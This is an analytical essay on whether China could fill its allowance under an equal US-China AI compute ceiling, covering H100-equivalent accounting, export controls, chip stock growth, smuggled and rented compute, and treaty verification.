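# Could China use the room under an equal compute ceiling without relief from US chip export controls?

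## Compute, AI chips and the export controls on China

An equal compute ceiling is a proposed term of an agreement between the United States and China on artificial intelligence (AI). Both countries would accept the same limit on compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. No such ceiling is in force. China has much less compute than the United States, so the limit could be well above what China has today. China's headroom would be the difference between the limit and the compute it has when the ceiling takes effect.

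If a treaty allowed China three times as many AI chips as it now has, Chinese factories might be unable to make the extra chips before the treaty expired, and US law might stop foreign companies from selling them to China. China could not then use the extra allowance, and its negotiators might wonder what the country had gained by accepting a limit. Whether this would happen depends on what Chinese factories can produce and which foreign goods US export controls keep out. Assessing both requires knowing how analysts count AI chips, what an AI chip consists of, and what the controls cover.

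### Why negotiators would count compute

AI chips are easier to limit by treaty than most other inputs to an AI model. They are expensive physical objects that only a handful of companies can make, and their sales leave records. Algorithms spread when researchers publish them or change employers, and training data is easy to copy. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates shipments from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate how AI compute divides between countries. Most of the shipment estimates have a 90 percent confidence interval about a factor of two wide, which is precise enough to follow a trend, but a treaty would presumably need something tighter, such as declared inventories and inspections.

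Compute is also at least a rough measure of what negotiators care about. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

Compute is also where the two countries differ most. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, and trails only in hardware. McGuire wants to keep the export controls, and this assessment supports that position. The hardware gap is easier to document. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States accounts for about 75 percent of total performance and China for 15 percent.

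### The H100-equivalent

AI chips vary so much in strength that a treaty could not simply count them. Analysts commonly convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the H100 made by the US company Nvidia, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates the figure like this:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

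"8-bit" is a short number format that AI developers now use widely. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The Ascend 950DT, which the Chinese company Huawei scheduled for late 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly 0.5 H100e. Huawei's older Ascend 910C does not natively support FP8, the floating-point version of the 8-bit format, and Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds for that chip in its study of Huawei's prospects against Nvidia.

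The same study estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. Converted to H100e, the figures are 880,000 and 23 million, or about one to twenty-six. The United States would therefore reach an equal compute ceiling with far fewer chips than China would need.

However, an H100e does not measure useful work. Epoch AI itself calls it an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications, and it omits some things that matter for a treaty.

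Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits, is probably the most serious omission. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn’t About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* calls arithmetic speed without it "only half the story". When a model generates text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and the arithmetic circuits sit idle if the memory is too slow. The two versions of Huawei's 950 have the same arithmetic silicon, so each counts as about 0.5 H100e, but the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT moves 4. An H100 moves 3.35, so 950DTs would provide more than twice as much bandwidth per H100e as H100s do.

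This affects national totals too. If Huawei relies only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI projects that its 2028 output will be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 3.2 percent in bandwidth. So a ceiling measured in H100e would understate what Chinese chips can do, at least for running models. According to McGuire, the US export controls limit both a chip's processing performance and its memory bandwidth.

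Software, however, can widen the gap between Chinese and Nvidia chips. McGuire reports a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that the Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, although its rated processing performance is about 80 percent of the H100's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In one set of measurements by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the same Nvidia system produced either 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip, depending on the software that ran the model.

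Networking is harder to judge. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and each spends time waiting for data from the others. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, all connected to each other at full speed. Huawei already links 384 and plans systems of 8,192, but at that size the speed of a connection depends on where the two chips sit. Epoch AI considers large systems arguably Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that the company does not publish the measurements needed to check. On balance, Epoch expects Huawei's chips to deliver less in practice than their H100e count suggests. If that is right, China would have less capability than the US under an equal ceiling.

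### What an AI chip consists of

The word "chip" usually means a finished package with several pieces of silicon inside. The logic die does the arithmetic. A factory uses light to print its circuits onto a silicon wafer, with either DUV lithography or the newer EUV lithography, which can print finer circuits. China cannot buy EUV machines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and supplies it with data. Both rest on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of tiny wires that connect the logic die to the memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM this way.

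Different companies do each job. Huawei and Cambricon design chips but depend on others for the silicon, much as Nvidia does.

| Stage | Companies that supply Nvidia | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia itself | Huawei (the Ascend line), Cambricon; also Biren, Baidu and Alibaba |
| Logic die | TSMC, in Taiwan | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, and on a smaller scale XMC |
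| Packaging | TSMC | Experienced packaging firms include JCET, Tongfu and Huatian |

The Chinese column shows where production is heading more than it shows past output. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix inside the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, so Huawei's past shipments are a poor guide to what China can make on its own.

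The scarcest component also limits the number of finished chips, because spare logic dies are useless without memory to package with them. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 (enough for 750,000 two-die 910Cs) but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough HBM. That forecast was apparently far too low, since Epoch AI later put the year's output at 800,000, but Huawei depended on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory for much of that output.

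### The three layers of US export control

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls mostly through licences. An exporter has to apply for a licence before shipping a listed item, and the Bureau announces in advance how it will treat applications. An exporter should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review".

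US export controls also cover some goods made abroad. Under the Bureau's foreign direct product rules, an item from another country falls under US law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose major equipment derives from them. These rules bar Huawei from getting around the controls by sending its designs to TSMC. McGuire notes that the controls force China to make its AI chips domestically.

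The US export controls on China, introduced in stages, cover finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately, and chipmaking tools.

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced licence requirements for advanced AI chips, for computers containing them and for specified chipmaking tools, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also required licences for other goods under US jurisdiction bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and for Americans who support such production. McGuire puts the threshold for chips at Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020.
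- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) followed up the 2022 rule. Epoch AI dates to this month the ban on the A800 and H800, versions of Nvidia's chips that had complied with the earlier limits.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to HBM, though an official notice, *New BIS License Type C71* (2024), describes an exception for some less advanced units. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary, counts 24 more types of chipmaking tool under control and 140 additions to the Entity List, the Bureau's register of restricted organisations.
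- 2025 to January 2026: Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip for China, in April 2025. Later that year, as the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, records, it announced that it would approve them, while President Trump refused China the stronger B30A. In December he announced sales of the H200, a chip much like the H100 but with better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* followed in January, moving the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions.

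Relief at each layer of the controls would help China use the headroom at a different speed. An imported chip adds to China's stock as soon as somebody installs it. Imported HBM would let Chinese firms finish packages for which they already have logic dies. Tools would add nothing until factories had installed them and learned to run them, but they could then raise output for years. The tool controls are also the most directly aimed at China's ability to fill a ceiling by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its 2022 rule partly because it considered China's ability to make advanced chips domestically contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests.

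The January 2026 change eased the controls only on finished chips. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applies to the same chips if a seller re-exports them or ships them from outside the United States. McGuire observes that the H200 contains a type of HBM that exporters may not send to China on its own, so a Chinese company may be able to buy that memory inside an American chip but not for use in a Chinese one. The controls he describes also let Chinese companies rent American chips through cloud services, so a treaty would have to settle whether rented compute counts against the ceiling.

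Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 decision leaves it unclear whether Washington wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or shape the conditions of its development. A cap would be fairly easy to reconcile with a treaty ceiling, because the ceiling could do part of what the controls do now. Slowing China's progress would be harder to reconcile, because Washington would have a reason to keep China from using the room under the ceiling. Chinese negotiators would also have to consider how quickly the licensing policy can change. Washington reversed itself on the H20 within a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which put the January 2026 rule into effect on the day of publication, could withdraw the permission just as fast.

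## What makes room under a ceiling usable

The chips to fill China's headroom (the ceiling minus its starting stock) would arrive over several years, whether China made them or imported them. Meanwhile, older chips would wear out and the agreement would have less time left. Three more terms help describe how much of the headroom China could use.

- Usable headroom is the part of the headroom that a country can fill within a stated time.
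- Nominal headroom is the rest, which the agreement permits but the country cannot fill within that time.
- Fill time is the number of years the country needs to bring its stock up to the ceiling.

Usable and nominal headroom always add up to the total headroom. The split depends on the time allowed, so a figure for usable headroom is meaningful only for a stated number of years.

### How a stock of chips grows

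A country's stock changes from one year to the next like this:

next year's stock = (1 − r) × this year's stock + domestic output + imports

Here r is the share of chips retired each year, and domestic output is the chips a country makes and keeps. Chips leave service when they fail, or when a newer chip does the same work for much less electricity. Strictly, r should be a share of compute, because the stock is measured in H100e. The two shares differ a little because the oldest and weakest chips usually go first, so a country that scraps a tenth of its chips probably loses less than a tenth of its compute. A single rate is still good enough to show how the equation behaves.

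In a hypothetical case, a country has 2 million H100e under a ceiling of 6 million, which gives it 4 million of headroom. It retires 10 percent of its stock a year and imports nothing.

| New H100e a year | Stock after five years | Usable headroom over five years | Nominal headroom | Fill time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.28 million | 3.28 million (82%) | 0.72 million | About 6.6 years |
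| 0.5 million | 3.23 million | 1.23 million (31%) | 2.77 million | Never |

Halving output reduces the country's net gain in compute by more than half, because old chips retire at the same rate however many new ones the factories make. In the first year, the country loses 200,000 H100e to retirement. Output of 1 million H100e therefore leaves a net gain of 800,000, while output of 500,000 leaves only 300,000.

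The "never" in the table follows from the same equation. As the stock grows, more chips retire each year, until retirements cancel out new production. If annual output is a constant D, the stock levels off when r × stock = D, or at D/r. With output of 0.5 million a year and a 10 percent retirement rate, that limit is 5 million, which is below the ceiling of 6 million. The country would hold about 4 million chips after ten years and slowly approach 5 million after that. Raising the ceiling to 60 million would not change how many chips it held.

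The full path is:

stock after t years = D/r + (starting stock − D/r) × (1 − r)^t

The distance between the stock and its limit shrinks by a tenth each year. A negotiator could also calculate the production needed to reach a given stock. Holding a stock of 6 million H100e takes 600,000 new H100e a year, so a country that starts below 6 million and makes no more than this will never reach it. Filling the room in five years takes about 1.18 million a year.

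The retirement rate matters about as much as the output. If chips lasted half as long, so that r were 20 percent, the stock would level off at 5 million even with an output of 1 million a year, and the country would fill only half of its headroom in five years. China is strong in electricity generation, so it could keep old, inefficient chips running for longer. This would nominally fill the ceiling faster, but ageing chips cost more to run.

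Constant output is the least realistic assumption here. If production began at 500,000 and grew by 30 percent a year, China would reach the ceiling in the sixth year. The growth rate of Chinese output therefore matters more than its current size.

Imports add to the stock just as domestic output does, but only for as long as they continue. If the country that makes 500,000 H100e a year also bought 1 million in the first year, it would fill 47 percent of its headroom in five years instead of 31 percent. The imported chips would then retire like any others, and the stock would still drift towards 5 million, which is below the ceiling.

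### Where the ceiling sits

An equal ceiling can be set between the two countries' stocks, at the American stock, or above it. Suppose the United States holds 10 million H100e and China 2 million, which is close to the five-to-one ratio in the supercomputer data. Suppose also that each year China makes 1 million, retires 10 percent of its stock and imports nothing. The last column assumes the United States stays at the ceiling or grows to meet it.

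| Ceiling | Effect on the United States | China's headroom | Share China fills in five years | US lead after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | Must cut 4 million | 4 million | 82% | 0.7 million |
| 10 million | Freezes | 8 million | 41% | 4.7 million |
| 15 million | May add 5 million | 13 million | 25% | 9.7 million |

China ends up with 5.28 million H100e in every row because its factories' output limits its stock, which never reaches the ceiling. Raising the ceiling therefore adds room that China can't use, while the United States can probably use all of it. With the ceiling at 15 million, the American lead grows from 8 million to 9.7 million H100e, although the ratio between the two stocks falls from 5 to about 2.8.

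The United States would presumably find a ceiling above its own chip stock the easiest to accept, since it would have nothing to give up at the start, but China could not use most of its room under such a ceiling. A ceiling between the two countries' stocks would give China room it could mostly fill, but the United States would have to destroy, sell or switch off 40 percent of its chips. China might still want a ceiling it could not reach because it would limit the United States, but that is a different benefit from room to grow.

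### What published plans would cap

Two detailed plans for a US-China agreement put their equal limits on something other than national stocks of chips.

One is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs. The parties would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e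 outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this limit would apply to almost any serious AI operation.

China could reach that training limit immediately. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed and 50 percent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. China could therefore use all the room under the MIRI draft's equal limit.

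The number of chips would still matter for running models, which the draft allows. None of the draft's four main components sets how many chips a country may own, so the United States could apparently keep its larger stock if inspectors could monitor it. The draft does include export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. Scher and colleagues list these controls among measures against proliferation, along with sanctions and visa bans, which suggests that the controls are mainly meant for countries outside the agreement.

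The other plan is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a year-by-year scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

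Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move almost all existing ones into data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says that the two countries would then observe a shared ceiling on the capabilities of AI models and raise it "at the same rate at the same time". Everyone in the world could use the resulting models. A country with fewer chips could therefore use models as good as anyone's but run fewer copies of them.

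The scenario divides the compute itself unequally. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, the 2040 split is 35 percent for the United States, 20 percent for China and 45 percent for the rest of the world. Before the deal, the shares are 80, 8 and 12 percent. China's stock goes from a tenth of the American stock to somewhat more than half.

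Some of that gain might happen anyway. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise from about 11 percent to about 15 percent by 2031 without a deal, and says that this matches forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. But it measures today's share in gigawatts, and less efficient chips need more power for the same H100e, so its figures may overstate China's share of H100e.

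Plan A also says little about how China would fill a ceiling with the factories it has now. Forethought calculates that the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 in the scenario, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Combined with the change in shares, this implies China's stock nearly triples every year for a decade. That growth depends on robots and very capable AI building the chip factories. The two governments would also decide where the chips come from, because they would tell TSMC, Intel and SMIC to supply only licensed customers. China's 20 percent could come from SMIC or from TSMC, depending on whom they licensed.

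The scenario also limits growth. Rodriguez and Cox describe nations holding it to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for compute, in which holders can sell allowances they do not need. Even room that China could not fill would therefore have a price. China could sell some of it, most likely to American companies, and those sales would widen the gap between the two countries.

Some people who take Plan A seriously would restrict hardware instead. Forethought leans towards an initial ban on new compute and new chip factories, with AI improving slowly through better software. It argues that a large stock of chips would make any later race faster and more dangerous. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a "Plan A*" with heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. An agreement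 that long would normally give China time to fill a lot of headroom, but not if it also held down chip production.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested a much simpler arrangement in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He considers this worse than a comprehensive deal that works well, because it gives up productive uses of the chips, but inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can check what a working one is doing. He has not put it forward as a rival to Plan A, which he calls "the best plan anyone's written up" in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

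Destroying equal fractions of each country's compute has a different effect from an equal ceiling. If the United States held 10 million H100e and China 2 million, and each destroyed half, they would have 5 million and 1 million. The gap would halve, but the ratio would stay at five to one. Under an equal ceiling of 6 million, the United States would destroy 4 million and China would lose nothing. Destruction alone creates no headroom, because it sets no limit on what either side builds next. If China made 1 million H100e a year, it would almost regain its old stock after one year, and the United States could rebuild too.

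Deep cuts also require an accurate count of each side's chips. Greenblatt expects that intelligence agencies could estimate the other side's stock to within about 5 percent. If a country hid 5 percent of its chips and destroyed 90 percent of the rest, it would keep nearly 15 percent of its stock instead of 10. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about half, so 5 percent looks optimistic unless both governments open their records.

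### How long the room has to last

A fill time of 6.6 years is short if the treaty lasts decades, but too long to be useful if it collapses after two years. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades between them, while the nuclear deal with Iran "barely made it two years". In two years, the country with 2 million H100e and a ceiling of 6 million would fill 38 percent of its headroom if it made 1 million a year, and 14 percent if it made half a million.

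Plan A says that even a well-implemented halt to AI progress could plausibly collapse "within a decade or so", according to a passage quoted in *Executive summary*, a digest of the scenario by the blogger hardlyworking1. Ten years would be enough for China to fill the room under the ceiling at 1 million H100e a year, but at half a million a year it would have filled only 49 percent.

The treaty's length may matter less than the date by which compute becomes decisive. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models and a supporter of tight export controls, expects transformative AI systems by 2028. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a US legal publication, that in his group's scenario superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody slowed down, and that he personally expects it sooner. If an agreement began in 2027 and the decisive year were 2028, a country that made 1 million H100e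 a year would have filled a fifth of its room by then. In that case, China could not use most of the room under a high ceiling before the decisive year, even if its factories did well.

Brookings, a US think tank, has published the opposite view. It considers pursuing superintelligence with ever more compute less promising, expects progress to come from useful applications, and cites GLM-5, a Chinese model that it says relies entirely on domestic chips. If that is right, room that China filled in 2033 would still be worth having, because Chinese companies would use the chips to serve customers and no single year would decide the contest.

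An agreement could also give China more time to build chips by delaying superintelligence. In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, which would give a slow producer ten more years. A ceiling far above the American stock of compute would leave China more room on paper, but it would slow AI much less and so give China less time to fill that room.

A country would also want to know whether it could keep the chips if the agreement failed. Under Plan A, China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where each is within easy reach of the other's military. If the deal breaks down, the two sides destroy this compute. Only a reserve in "cold storage" survives, divided in the same proportions as the two countries' compute before the deal. Forethought calculates that China's stock would fall from about half the size of the American stock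 to a tenth. China would lose almost everything it had gained just as the race resumed. However, Forethought doubts that governments would really destroy such valuable compute, and if they did not, China would enter the race with far more compute than it had before the agreement.

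## How much compute China holds, including smuggled and rented chips

China's room under an equal compute ceiling depends on how much compute it already has, which outside analysts can only estimate. Their main estimates for the end of 2025 range from about 1.1 million to 2.8 million H100e, mostly because they counted different chips. The lowest estimate leaves out smuggled chips, and the highest includes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

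### Chips that Chinese companies bought or made

The lowest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), is that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, gives the underlying numbers as 1.12 million of 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Google alone holds about 5 million H100e.

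Epoch AI bases this count on sales by five chip designers, of which only Huawei is Chinese. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that the other Chinese designers (Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and five smaller companies) have sold chips totaling about 200,000 H100e, compared with 700,000 from Huawei. Both counts include chips that have since burned out, so China's working stock is somewhat smaller.

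Both counts include about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e because the H20 does arithmetic slowly and the unit doesn't count its fast memory. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

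The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing, with two cases accounting for about 250,000 of that. Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases represent between 10 and 80 percent of the real total, with a median of 25 percent. It makes a second estimate from the number of sellers inside China and how much each one handles. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000. These medians are reassuringly close, although both methods draw on some of the same cases.

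Other estimates are lower. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Its estimate differs from Epoch AI's mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. A single indictment led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, so further court cases could change all these median estimates.

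China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

| Part of China's compute, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.12 million | 1.16 million |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | Not counted | 0.20 million |
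| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 0.45 million |
| **Total in Chinese hands** | **1.78 million** | **1.82 million** |
| Rented abroad | Not counted | 1.03 million |
| **Total with rented chips** | | **2.84 million** |

The estimates in the first row agree closely because ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI. The totals in Chinese hands agree partly by chance, because Epoch AI has a higher figure for smuggling but leaves out the small chipmakers. If Epoch AI is right about smuggling and ChinaTalk is right about the small chipmakers, China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate alone means that total could be between 1.6 and 2.9 million.

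### Two rough checks

A second article under the same title, which ChinaTalk published a day later, estimates China's stock from what its AI services seem to need. The author estimates that running models for users takes 237,000 H100e around the clock. Such chips are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so China would need 431,000. Training adds 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000. The author then assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Dividing by 20 percent gives 2.8 million, almost exactly the first article's total including rented chips.

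This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The last step divides 558,000 H100e by 20 percent, and the source's own range for that share, 10 to 30 percent, gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already allows for idle chips. Spread over a year, the training work would keep about 34,000 H100e busy, so the compute in use at any moment is about 270,000. Dividing that by 20 percent gives only about 1.4 million.

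The Chinese government publishes its own totals in different units. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's first article quotes an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. An H100 is rated at about 2 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and half that in 16-bit, so the official total equals about 800,000 H100e if officials counted 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. The number format isn't given, and it is unclear whether the total includes smuggled chips or processors too weak to appear in the other counts. The 16-bit reading is fairly close to the estimates in the table, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

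### The American stock and the ratio between the two

Large American companies named in Epoch AI's data own about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e it covers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world total. Another 3.4 million H100e belong to smaller or unknown owners, some of them presumably American.

By these figures, American companies own about 14 times as much compute as Chinese companies. Counting smuggled chips and those made by smaller Chinese chipmakers lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

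In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China's share is probably higher in this estimate than in the ownership data because Chinese customs records include at least some of the smuggled servers.

The five-to-one ratio in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* comes from a list of known computing clusters. Such lists are a poor guide to China's compute, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use similar data from Epoch AI, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. Sales data avoid part of this problem because chipmakers' reported revenue includes chips in data centres that no one has identified.

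A ceiling equal to the American stock at the end of 2025 would therefore have been about 16 million H100e, leaving China about 14 million of headroom, or seven times what it held. Both numbers are already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at that rate, the world would have about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, nearly 40 million of them American. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that China would own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026, which would be no more than 2 million H100e. A ceiling at the American level would then leave China more than 35 million H100e of headroom. Signing a year later would thus more than double China's headroom without increasing its capacity to make chips.

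### Rented compute

King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e from cloud providers. The lower figure is the amount they are known to rent, according to journalists and company statements. The upper figure is what remains of all the AI chips sold since 2022 after King subtracts those in China, those owned by companies that do not rent out compute, and those set aside for leading American AI developers. China could use that much only if nobody else rented any, and King thinks the real number is probably near 670,000. ChinaTalk's simulation gives about 1 million, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. That estimate depends heavily on a single cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

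Adding even the low estimate would increase Epoch AI's count of owned compute by 60 percent. Rented chips are also often better than the ones China can buy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,000 H100e) through a Japanese cloud provider. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

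The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, so distance may not be the main obstacle to training on chips abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that distant chips are much use for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel, but one of its readers replied that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger problem.

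On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule to tighten control of remote access to advanced chips, including access through data centres in third countries. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had understood that renting out computing power was not an export, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical exports, and that Nvidia will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

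The Bureau's authority over cloud services is less clear than its authority over shipments. IAPS, a US policy institute, says in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the act would settle the question, although it considers the Senate bill's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The House passed its version in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted by mid-November. China's rented compute could therefore shrink before any agreement begins, particularly if Washington does not let existing contracts continue until they expire.

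### Whose ceiling would rented chips count against?

A treaty could assign a rented chip to the country where it is located, the owner's country, or the customer's country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database assigns chips by the owner's country, so a cluster that Oracle rents to ByteDance counts as American.

Counting chips by location would leave a large gap in an agreement between only two countries, because chips in a third country such as Malaysia would count against neither ceiling and both sides could keep building there. Counting by owner would include American companies' foreign data centres but miss those of Malaysian or Japanese providers. It would also count every chip that an American company rented to China against the American ceiling, even though a Chinese customer was using it.

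Counting rented chips toward the customer's total fits the purpose of a ceiling best, since the customer decides what the chips do. If China has 2 million H100e of its own and rents another million, this rule would reduce its headroom from 14 million to 13 million under a 16 million ceiling, and from 4 million to 3 million under a 6 million ceiling, which is a more serious loss. If King's upper bound were somehow true, China would start 5 million above the lower ceiling before building anything.

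This rule would be hard to apply because there is little evidence of how much compute is rented. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would give a figure. King is not aware of providers sharing these figures with the US government either. Rentals also change from month to month, so negotiators would have to decide whether to count a country's average use or its peak.

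China would presumably prefer to count rented chips against the owner's or the host's allowance, because its companies could then rent compute on top of China's own full allowance. But this would help China little if the Bureau's new rule works. Washington or the provider can also cut off rented chips, whichever way they are counted.

### What inspection would do to smuggled chips

Without inspections, each government has to rely on estimates of the other's stock, and these can differ widely. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration expected Huawei to make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. A bill described in Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes* would require the US government to assess China's chips, data centres and computing capacity every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that yearly estimates would be good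 enough to regulate chip exports, because an error would go uncorrected for a year and the chips sold in that time would last for several more years.

A ceiling would need a firmer count of chips. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which each country declares its existing chips when it joins, and inspectors then track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

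Such a registry would be awkward for China because its smuggled chips would be hard to explain. Nvidia had no general permission to sell H100s or B200s there. Inspectors who could see the chips' serial numbers could identify the original buyers from Nvidia's sales records. The legal risk would fall mainly on the suppliers, since selling these chips is not illegal inside China, but Beijing might not want to expose those suppliers.

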